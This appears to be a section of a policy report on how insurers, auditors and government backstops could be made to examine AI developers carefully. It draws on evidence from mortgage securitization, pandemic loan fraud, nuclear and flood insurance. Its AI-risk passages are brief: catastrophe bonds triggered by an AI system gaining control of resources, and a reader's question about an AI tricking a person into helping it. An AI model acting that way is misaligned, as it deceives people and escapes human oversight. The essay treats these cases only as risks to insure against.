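Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for this effect among more than a million home loans from 2001 through 2006. They used a quirk in the market for risky ("subprime") mortgages, where investors preferred borrowers with a credit score of at least 620. A lender could therefore sell a loan made to someone with a score of 621 more easily than one made to someone with 619, even though the two borrowers were nearly identical.

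The clearest results were for "low-documentation" loans, where borrowers gave little proof of their income. There were more than twice as many securitized loans just above the cutoff as just below it. Loans just above it defaulted more often within two years, although they should have been slightly safer. The difference was 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%, or roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

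For loans with full documentation, Keys and colleagues found a similar cutoff at 600 but no significant difference in defaults. Their explanation is that a lender can pass documents on to a buyer, but the buyer can't see how hard the lender tried to find out whether, say, the borrower's income was stable. Much of the work of examining an AI developer involves judgments that are just as hard to verify, so that work may be the most likely to suffer when someone else bears the loss.

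Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offer another explanation for the jump in defaults. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had required lenders to use credit score cutoffs to decide how closely to examine borrowers. Lenders may have taken more care below 620 because of this requirement, not because they expected to be unable to sell the loans.

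Keys and colleagues' main data included only loans that lenders had sold, so they could not show whether the proportion sold rose at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. They found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the proportion sold did not.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans only private investors might buy. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults, but not in the proportion sold, among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

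Keys and colleagues also found that the differences at the cutoff shrank while laws against abusive lending in Georgia and New Jersey made loans harder to sell. But these laws restricted risky lending directly as well, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws had no effect on the proportion of loans sold.

In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) studied both sold and kept loans and again found that securitization affected how lenders screened low-documentation subprime borrowers. The effect may well be real for these loans, but given Bubb and Kaufman's objections, the jump at 620 is a poor measure of its size.

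Like servicing agents, these lenders passed most losses to others, but they had more to lose than a WYO company. Buyers could refuse their loans, and contracts often made them buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale. *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017) points out that such protections work only if the lender stays in business. The lender therefore needs enough capital of its own.

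### What happened when issuers had to keep 5%

After the crisis, Congress required companies that securitize loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, with some exemptions. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, compared commercial mortgages that came under the rule with exempt ones, before and after it took effect. Under the rule, the share of a property's value that owners could borrow was 3.6 percentage points lower, and their loans got into trouble less often than similar loans outside the rule.

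This is better evidence than the dispute over credit scores, because the rule changed how much of the loss the companies bore. It also suggests that bearing a small share can be enough to prompt a precaution that costs little. Asking for a larger down payment costs a lender little, though it may lose some customers. Months of testing an AI model would cost far more, so a 5% share might not be enough.

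A larger stake can also lead a firm to take more risk. *Mandatory Retention Rules and Bank Risk* (Cheng 2023), a Bank of Canada working paper, studies banks that issued securities backed by home loans. After the retention rule took effect, their delinquency rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points, which suggests closer monitoring. But the banks also moved toward riskier assets overall. Cheng's explanation is that a bank's owners keep the gains from a gamble that succeeds, while its creditors bear much of the loss if the bank fails. An AI insurer with too little capital would have the same incentive to gamble.

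### Pandemic loans with full guarantees

Lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program were much closer to servicing agents, because they earned fees while the government bore the losses. From April 2020, the US government used about 4,800 lenders to give forgivable loans to small businesses that kept their workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the researchers' business school, Texas McCombs, the fees were up to 5% of a loan, with higher percentages on smaller loans. They totaled $38 billion.

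Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the loan records for signs of false information: unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that contradicted the borrower's application to another program. Griffin (2022), *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, reported 1.41 million questionable loans worth $64.2 billion, including 938 loans of $20,000 each for "miscellaneous crop farming" in downtown Chicago.

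About 12% of all loans had at least one of these warning signs, compared with 23% of those from financial technology ("fintech") lenders, which operate mostly online. Some of these signs will reflect honest mistakes or errors in the data rather than fraud. But the fintechs' lending did not improve with experience, and their rate of suspicious loans in 2021 was four times the rate at the start of the program. An earlier draft, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), also found that lenders commonly gave a second loan to borrowers whose first loan from them had looked suspicious.

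Kruger blamed the program for using "a middleman who doesn't have any exposure to whether fraud is being committed". That explains why lenders might be careless, but not why some were more careless than others, since traditional banks had no exposure either. Two fintechs, Square and Intuit, were among the lenders with the lowest rates of suspicious loans. Griffin notes that both already had good reputations and many customers. Dishonest borrowers may also have looked for lenders known to ask few questions.

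So some companies were fairly careful with none of their own capital at risk, but the program let the less careful ones grow. Fintechs made less than 5% of the loans in the first round and more than 80% by May 2021, and the four largest each earned about $1 billion in fees. Not all of this growth was bad, because fintechs also reached small businesses that had no relationship with a bank.

The formula for worthwhile checks can understate the share of losses an insurer needs to bear, because a lender that rejects a doubtful application loses its fee. On a $20,000 loan with a 5% fee, a lender that bore 5% of the losses would break even on a borrower it knew would never repay. If it bore 20%, it would reject any loan with more than a 25% chance of a total loss. Likewise, if the government paid an insurer a fee for each AI developer the insurer approved, the insurer's share of the losses would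 have to outweigh both the fee and the cost of the tests.

The British government guaranteed 100% of Bounce Back Loans, which went up to £50,000, and 80% of loans under another program for businesses, which left lenders to bear 20% of the loss. *Default, Fraud, and Fraud Classification in UK COVID-19 Loan Schemes* (Wilson and Kacer, 2026) covers about a million loans from the two programs. The odds of default were about three times as high with the full guarantee, and the odds of recorded fraud were about 160 times as high.

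These figures are weak evidence of the effect of bearing 20% of the loss, because the two programs also had different rules on checking. The government told lenders not to assess the credit of Bounce Back borrowers, while lenders in the other program had to judge whether the business was viable. The figures mainly show what happens when lenders bear none of the loss and are not told to check.

The full guarantee also affected what lenders did after a loan defaulted. The program's rules let a lender reclaim the money even if the loan was fraudulent. The National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* concluded that lenders therefore had limited commercial incentive to do more than the rules required. Wilson and Kacer identified 1,904 loans to companies that had dissolved before the pandemic or had formed after the government announced the program. A quick search of the public company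 register would have exposed all of these loans. The main banks recorded 14% of the defaults on them as fraud, compared with 1.4% at newer "challenger" banks.

Peru's program allows a cleaner comparison because the guarantee fell in steps as loans got larger. *The Credit-Risk Trade-Off of Loan Guarantees* (Casavilca-Silva and Sarmiento-Villena, 2025) compares new borrowers whose loans were just above and just below the sizes at which the guarantee fell.

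| Size of loan at the step | Lender's share of the loss | Result of the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| $23,685 | Rises from 2% to 5% | Slightly fewer late payments at first, but more bad loans after two years |
| $197,370 | Rises from 5% to 10% | Less credit at first, then rapid growth and more repayment problems |

Giving lenders a slightly larger share of the loss did not reliably make lending safer. The formula suggests a reason. At the lower step, the lender stood to lose only about $710 more if the borrower defaulted, so a check that cut the chance of default by ten percentage points would be worth only $71 more to the lender.

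### Why nuclear insurers inspect plants

Nuclear power is much closer to AI than small business loans are, because an accident could cause enormous losses and the government limits what the industry must pay. But nuclear insurers, unlike servicing agents, have their own capital at risk.

American Nuclear Insurers, an association of insurers and reinsurers, has pooled its members' money since 1956. In 2021 it covered every operating commercial reactor in the US and believed it was the country's only source of third-party nuclear liability insurance (American Nuclear Insurers (2021), a letter for a Department of Energy inquiry). Its policies pay up to $500 million per site. If an accident at any operator's plant costs more than that, all the reactor operators share the excess.

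The association sends engineers to inspect the plants. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that the inspections protect its members and their reinsurers and provide information for underwriting and pricing. The engineers also recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful, and review unusual events and planned changes at the plants.

A government would want something very similar from an AI insurer. If a year of inspections reduced the chance of a $500 million payment by 0.2 percentage points, as in the example of the $10 billion loss, the association could spend up to $1 million on them without expecting to lose money.

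But insurers also have reason to concentrate on the losses they are most likely to pay. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* describes inspections aimed at workers' routine radiation exposure. The insurance was originally meant for major accidents, but claims from workers had become a more likely source of losses. The inspections were probably useful, but they show how having money at risk can lead insurers to focus on ordinary claims rather than catastrophes.

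The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspect nuclear plants. That makes it hard to know how much safety the insurers add, especially as there are no similar uninsured American plants to compare. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available at Three Mile Island when its reactor had a serious accident in 1979, according to the NRC. One accident doesn't prove that the insurers were careless, but it shows that having money at risk didn't guarantee safety.

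The plant operators own another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It has its own loss prevention department and uses a panel of nuclear engineers, according to the rating agency AM Best. Its owners lose money if any member has an expensive accident, so they have reason to accept inspections of their own plants if the other members' plants are inspected too.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) treats nuclear insurance as a successful model for AI and expects insurers to study the causes of accidents, monitor developers and advise them on prevention. The inspections support this view for insurers with large sums at stake, but they give little reason to expect the same work from an insurer that earns only a fee.

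Having money at stake does not always make an insurer check carefully, as cyber insurers' uneven enforcement of their security requirements shows. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation* (2025), a memo from a national security think tank, finds that they seldom use claims to hold customers to their security promises, perhaps for fear of losing business or losing in court. A nuclear insurer with hardly any competitors has less reason to fear losing customers over a strict inspection.

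### A first layer or a percentage of every loss

An insurer that can afford to lose $200 million could bear either the first $200 million of any loss or a fixed percentage of every loss. A 2% share would also cost it $200 million in a $10 billion catastrophe, but in a smaller accident it would pay much less than if it bore the first $200 million.

| Total loss | Insurer bears the first $200 million | Insurer bears 2% of every loss |
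|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $2 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $200 million |

The first layer is better for preventing accidents because it gives the insurer the same incentive to prevent the $10 billion catastrophe and a much stronger one to prevent smaller losses. It will also produce claims more often, so the insurer will learn sooner if its underwriting is poor.

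Once a loss is large, an insurer has more reason to check claims carefully if it bears a percentage of the loss than if it bears only the first layer. Suppose that after a catastrophe the insurer could spend $5 million on investigators who would reduce the claims accepted as valid from $10 billion to $9 billion. If it bore the first $200 million of the loss, it would save nothing on claims, because it would owe the full $200 million either way. If it bore 2% of the loss, it would save $20 million.

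A contract could require the insurer to bear both the first $100 million of losses and 1% of anything above that, which would cost it $199 million in a $10 billion catastrophe. The cyber insurance memo recommends a similar federal program, in which the government would share losses with insurers above a threshold, up to a cap.

The mortgage rule lets companies hold a first-loss piece, a percentage of every class of security, or a mixture. In Cheng's model, a first-loss piece gives a bank more reason to monitor borrowers, but also more reason to gamble.

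Who holds the first-loss piece matters. Flynn, Ghent and colleagues (2020), in *Informational Efficiency in Securitization after Dodd-Frank*, found that investors accepted lower returns on commercial mortgage deals that used only a first-loss piece, possibly because they saw it as a sign of good loans. Furfine and Zborowski (2026), in *Selling Risk Retention Bonds Signals Low Quality Collateral*, dispute this. They point out that issuers in practice sell these pieces, and find that the loans in such deals perform worse.

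An AI insurer could pass its share of the loss to a reinsurer, as most crop insurers do with part of theirs. The government could forbid this, or allow it only if the reinsurer did its own checks. The mortgage rule sets a similar condition for commercial mortgages, where a specialist investor can hold the first-loss piece in place of the issuer only if the investor examines every loan before the deal.

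### What retention costs

Making insurers keep more of the risk raises prices. In Furfine's study, the 5% rule added about 0.47 percentage points to interest rates, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan, even though the loans had become safer.

The cost could be much higher for AI. In the example of the $10 billion loss, the insurer needs $2.5 billion at risk before it will pay for the tests. If investors want a 10% return and the money earns 4% in safe investments, customers have to make up the other 6%, or $150 million a year. The tests save only $15 million a year after their own cost, so it would make no sense to tie up $2.5 billion just to get an insurer to do this one set of tests.

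The comparison is less bleak if the same capital encourages many useful checks or can back several unrelated risks. A property insurer can use it for houses in both Nebraska and Florida, because one storm won't hit both. According to the FDD memo, cyber insurers find this harder because their customers all rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. AI developers may share weaknesses too. The memo adds that insurers need more capital for each dollar of cover when they are unsure of the risk, which raises prices and limits how much cover they can sell.

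Some insurers would refuse to bear a large share of the loss. *Screening in Loan Guarantee Programs* notes that some small businesses look so risky that no lender will accept them unless the government guarantees nearly the whole loan. An AI insurer might treat a developer with a new and poorly understood system the same way. A $2.5 billion share would be at least fifty times the most AI cover that specialist insurers now offer one customer.

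## Other ways to secure careful work, with or without insurers

If insurers can't bear a large enough share of an extreme loss, a government can still change how it pays them, how it checks their work and which firms it hires. It can also sell part of the risk to investors, or do without insurers.

### Paying for costs, and paying part of the fee later

An insurer on a fixed fee loses money on every extra test. In an earlier example, running tests that save the government $10 million a year on average would leave the insurer $2 million worse off. If the government reimbursed the audited cost of the tests, the insurer would neither gain nor lose by running them. It could earn its profit from a separate fixed fee that would not rise with its spending.

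FEMA's contract with its direct servicing agent allows for extra work. GAO found that FEMA paid the contractor another $830,070 to carry out the 2012 flood insurance law and $125,531 for a 2014 law that changed parts of it. Two WYO companies said they had no way to request extra money for the same changes. An AI insurer would need a clause like the contractor's, because a developer might release a model that requires new tests partway through the contract.

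Reimbursing an insurer for tests removes one reason to skip them, but doesn't encourage it to choose the right ones. The insurer might run many easy tests, or buy tests from an affiliate at a high price. The poor records behind flood insurers' bills for engineers and other experts suggest that the government would have to approve a testing budget in advance and audit the bills.

Holding back part of the fee would give the insurer something to lose. Suppose the government agrees to pay $5 million a year for examining a developer, but holds back $2 million of it for five years and releases it only if reviewers find no careless work. An insurer that skipped some tests to save $1 million would lose money on average if the reviewers had more than a 50% chance of noticing.

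Delay weakens the incentive, though. To a company that wants a 10% annual return, $2 million in five years is worth about $1.24 million today, so the reviewers would need a chance of about 80%. If the government paid 4% annual interest on the money, the required chance would be about 66%.

A stricter contract could let the government keep all the money it is holding if the insurer does poor work. Ignoring interest, that would be $10 million after five years, and an insurer that skipped the tests would expect to lose more than it saved even if the reviewers had only a 10% chance of noticing. This resembles capital at risk, except that the insurer would lose the money because of poor work rather than high insured losses.

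Payment has to depend on a review of the work, not on whether a disaster happens. If careless work left a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the chance of one within five years would be only about 5%. An insurer that expected to lose its $2 million only if that happened would value the threat at less than $100,000.

The government could also reclaim fees it has already paid, which would help if it discovered carelessness after ten years. But by then the insurer might have spent the money or closed, so holding money back is more reliable.

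Deciding what counts as careless is the hardest part. After a disaster, reviewers would know which test would have revealed the danger, and might blame an insurer that had made a reasonable choice. Insurers would also charge more to make up for the delayed payment, and a small specialist firm might not be able to wait five years for 40% of its fee.

### Repeating the work without seeing the first result

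The government could have a second team re-examine a random sample of developers. This team would need the same access as the first, but should not see the first team's conclusions until it had reached its own. By contrast, FEMA's inspectors see the adjuster's estimate when they reinspect a flooded house, and may find it easier to accept that estimate than to work out a new one.

The smallest penalty that would discourage an insurer from cutting corners is:

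Penalty = money saved by cutting corners ÷ (chance of a second examination × chance that it exposes the problem)

An insurer that could save $1 million by working carelessly would have to face a penalty of at least $5 million if the government rechecked a quarter of developers and the second team found the problem 80% of the time. If the government rechecked every developer, $1.25 million would be enough. Rechecking all five major developers at $5 million per examination would cost $25 million a year. That is expensive, but in the previous section's example, a single set of tests would reduce the average loss from one developer by $20 million a year.

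The government should penalize false alarms as well as missed dangers. Otherwise, the insurer would be safest calling every developer dangerous. FEMA's repayment rule is similarly one-sided, since a company must repay an overpayment but usually loses little if it underpays.

Penalizing both overpayments and underpayments also requires records of both. Most of the WYO companies GAO interviewed said they did not usually track underpayments. FEMA officials said underpayments were generally small and typically came from arithmetic mistakes. That may be true, but it's hard to be confident without better records.

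Two careful teams can also disagree. One company told GAO that three experienced adjusters might produce three slightly different estimates for the same claim. Two teams' estimates of the chance of an unprecedented AI catastrophe could differ by a factor of ten or more, and nobody could prove which was right. If the government penalized every difference, both teams would have a reason to give whatever estimate they thought was conventional.

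It would be fairer to penalize a team for missing or inventing facts. For example, a team might overlook an unprotected copy of a model or report a serious weakness that an existing safeguard already blocks. A third group of experts could settle disputes.

A second examination is least useful when both teams use the same tests and miss the same danger, so hiring teams with different methods would help. The government could also plant a known flaw in a test copy of a model and see which teams find it.

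### GAO's alternatives to Write Your Own

In 2009 and again in 2016, GAO considered three other ways for FEMA to organize flood insurance. All of them would leave the flood losses with the NFIP.

| System | Who sells policies | Who services policies | Whom FEMA would oversee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | WYO companies and the direct servicing agent | WYO companies, mostly through vendors, and the direct servicing agent | About 75 companies in 2016 |
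| Contract with one or more insurers | The chosen insurers | The chosen insurers | The chosen insurers |
| Contract with a single vendor | Independent insurance agents | The vendor | One vendor |
| Contracts with several vendors | WYO companies | The chosen vendors | The vendors and the companies |

Most of the ten companies GAO interviewed in 2016 preferred the present system. They knew roughly what it would cost them, and most thought becoming federal contractors would mean more regulation. They also had an interest in keeping a system that paid them. Most of the vendors and other organizations GAO consulted stated no preference between the present system and the alternatives.

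Contracting with only a few insurers would let FEMA work more closely with each one. But the other insurers could no longer offer their customers flood insurance along with home and car insurance, so fewer people might buy it. Handling claims after a major hurricane might also be harder with fewer companies.

Using a single vendor would worsen that problem, and one company said no firm had the infrastructure to run the whole program. Some companies also worried that losing bidders would stop maintaining their own flood operations, leaving the same vendor to win every later contract.

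Many of the organizations found the third alternative, contracts with several vendors, the most appealing of the three. In May 2015, nine vendors serviced about 85% of federal flood policies, so FEMA could have directly overseen the firms doing most of the work. FEMA would have paid the vendors, and the insurers would have earned only a bonus for sales. Some insurers objected that they would lose control over customer service while their reputations still depended on it. They might also have less reason to promote flood insurance.

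A backstop for AI developers would have only a handful of customers and would not need thousands of insurance agents, so the government could use fewer contractors without losing sales. But it would be at greater risk of depending on one firm, because few firms could do the work. To reduce that risk, it could hire two or three firms and regularly switch the developers between them. Each firm would then know that a competitor would soon examine the same developer and might find what it had missed. After each switch, though, the new firm would have to spend time learning how the developer works.

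### The direct servicing agent and online sales

FEMA already has an alternative to WYO companies: NFIP Direct, the part of the flood program that its direct servicing agent runs. *NFIP Direct System*, a DHS privacy assessment, explains that NFIP Direct issues policies directly to property owners, processes claims and pays commissions to insurance agents. It also services policies for houses that have flooded repeatedly, and group policies for disaster victims. A homeowner can use it if a WYO company can't or won't issue a policy.

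FEMA has given this contract to more than one firm. Marsh (2017), an insurance broker, announced that FEMA had chosen its subsidiary Torrent Technologies. According to ProgramBusiness' *National Flood Insurance Program Selects National Flood Services NFIP Direct Service Provider*, the contractor at another time was National Flood Services, which said the business had about 650,000 policies and more than 30,000 agents. FEMA can therefore replace the firm without closing the service. An AI backstop would need a similar fallback if private insurers refused to examine a developer.

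In October 2026 FEMA also began selling flood policies on its own website, Floodsmart.gov, where customers could previously get a quote but not buy a policy. Customers enter details such as the foundation type, elevation and location of heating equipment, then buy online or take the quote to an insurance agent. The option is available in almost 22,700 communities, according to San Bernardino American News' *Easily Prepare for Floods* (2026), which carries FEMA's announcement for California.

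NFIP Direct probably issues the policies that people buy on the website, although FEMA did not name the issuer when it announced the tool. The announcement distinguished buying on the website from buying through a "local or national carrier", which suggests that no WYO company takes part in the online sale. But one might, because FEMA's 2022 *Request for Information* asked insurers whether they would sell flood policies online if FEMA provided the technology. The NFIP bears the losses whether or not a WYO company takes part.

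A homeowner who buys insurance online has no agent to help record the building's details. The homeowner might get these wrong by mistake, or on purpose to get a lower price, but agents make mistakes too.

Big I (2022), the independent insurance agents' association, warned in its response to FEMA's request that online customers would be unable to discuss the coverage before buying. Its members earn commissions on flood policies, so they have an interest in opposing online sales, but the concern is reasonable because a buyer may not know that a private policy would suit them better.

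FEMA can do without insurers here because it already sets the price centrally and the policy is standard. Pricing is the difficult part of covering an AI developer, and a government could hardly do it from a form the developer fills in.

### Investors who bear losses but do none of the work

FEMA has also separated bearing losses from servicing policies by buying reinsurance for the NFIP. In January 2017 it paid private reinsurers $150 million to cover 26% of the losses between $4 billion and $8 billion from any one flood. Hurricane Harvey struck that August, and the reinsurers paid the maximum they owed, $1.042 billion. In 2018 FEMA added a $500 million catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a flood is costly enough. Reinsurance contracts last a year and the bonds three years, so FEMA has to keep buying cover. For 2025 it bought $757.8 million of cover from reinsurers.

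The reinsurers don't adjust claims, but overpaid claims can cost them money. Under the 2017 contract, a $10,000 overpayment would have cost them $2,600 if total losses were between $4 billion and $8 billion. The WYO company that made the mistake would have lost nothing when it paid the claim. Reinsurance therefore protects the NFIP's finances without giving WYO companies any more reason to be careful.

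A government could still check an insurer's estimates against the prices that reinsurers and investors would accept for the risk. If an AI insurer put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% but investors demanded a price that implied 2%, the government would have good reason to ask why.

In AI Frontiers, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors for taking the risk, and if a specified disaster occurred, some or all of their money would go toward the damage. Because the money would already be set aside, an investor's bankruptcy could not leave the bill unpaid.

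Reti and Weil assume investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would pay for only half of a $10 billion disaster.

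Developers would pay less for cover if they scored better on an independent index of their safety practices. On $100 million of cover, a developer that reduced its rate from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. That saving could pay for useful precautions, as long as they improved its score.

The index would depend on evaluators being careful, but they would not lose money if they were wrong. Reti and Weil compare it to a credit rating, which is worrying because rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Investors could do their own checks, but each would have little reason to. If tests reduced the yearly chance of losing a $500 million bond by 0.2 percentage points, they would save investors $1 million a year in total, on average, but an investor with 2% of the bond would save only $20,000.

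The disaster that triggers payment would also be hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the actual harm. Payment could instead depend on the whole industry's losses, but then a careful developer's bond might pay out because of another developer's carelessness.

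One reader of the proposal asked how such rules would treat an AI system that tricked a person into helping it. Another objected that the worst catastrophes might leave no courts or industry. Catastrophe bonds suit disasters serious enough to need outside money but that still leave someone able to measure the damage and pay the victims.

### Government cover without insurers

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover developers directly. Any developer that uses more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run. Trout would leave out private insurers so that the government could influence developers' incentives itself rather than through an intermediary.

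The fee would reflect the risk. Suppose it equaled the expected yearly loss from a $10 billion disaster. A developer that cut the chance of the disaster from 1.0% to 0.8% would pay $80 million instead of $100 million, so it would have good reason to spend $5 million on the tests needed to achieve that. As the previous section showed, an insurer that could lose at most $200 million would not pay for those tests. The fee avoids this problem because the developer pays it before the disaster, when it still has the money.

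A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. Experts, most of them independent but some from the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey. Trout would reward their answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which people give their own opinion and also predict what others will say. Experts earn more for an answer that is more common than people predicted.

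For example, suppose the survey asks whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above 1%. The experts predict that 25% of them will say yes, but 40% do. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "yes" scores about 0.47 and "no" about −0.22. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and can expect to earn the most by answering "yes".

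This works only if experts expect most of the others to be honest, but developers have an obvious reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests either offering much larger rewards for honest answers or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, a developer could still exaggerate the risk from its competitors to raise their fees. Trout would also fine developers for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

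Some of the money from the fees would go to safety research, with larger government contributions for projects that several developers supported.

The plan would be cheaper than inspecting every developer, and developers could reveal what they know about a risk without handing over their secrets. However, a survey mainly collects what experts already know. The rewards might encourage them to learn more, but outside experts can't test a model without access to it.

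A careful developer might not get a lower fee either. Trout mentions individual fees, but the sample survey question covers any model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on computing power, two developers who used the same amount would pay the same however carefully they worked. Trout makes a similar criticism of the government's fees for covering nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power and not on how safely the operator ran it.

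Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. Even with the survey, the government would still need someone to settle claims.

By 2025 Trout had returned to the idea of using insurers, and wanted the law to require developers to insure against catastrophes and to bar a developer from meeting that requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Trout and colleagues would also have private insurers cover the first layer of losses. They argue that the similar system for nuclear power made insurers confident enough to take on more risk than they otherwise would have, and that it has earned the government a modest profit.

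### Evaluators inside the developers

Independent evaluators already examine AI developers without selling insurance or bearing losses. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

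| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; others have less access | Four organizations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| What the company can do about a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

An insurer would need this kind of access to examine a developer properly. METR works with both companies, so it may also notice weaknesses they share, which separate insurers could miss.

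Unlike insurers, the evaluators have no policies to sell, so they don't lose a premium if they criticize a developer. They have reputations to protect, and their reports let other experts judge their work. But they won't have to pay if they miss a danger, and they may hesitate to publish criticism that could end their access. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they work for a regulator with legal power over the bank.

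Some redactions are reasonable, since a detailed account of a security weakness could help an attacker. But a redaction could also hide the information an underwriter most needs, and a delay could keep a warning from the public until after a model's release. A government could avoid this by requiring, as a condition of the backstop, that evaluators send it their full reports before each release, even if the public sees a shorter version later. It could also make evaluators' access a condition, so that a developer that ended it after a bad report would lose its cover.
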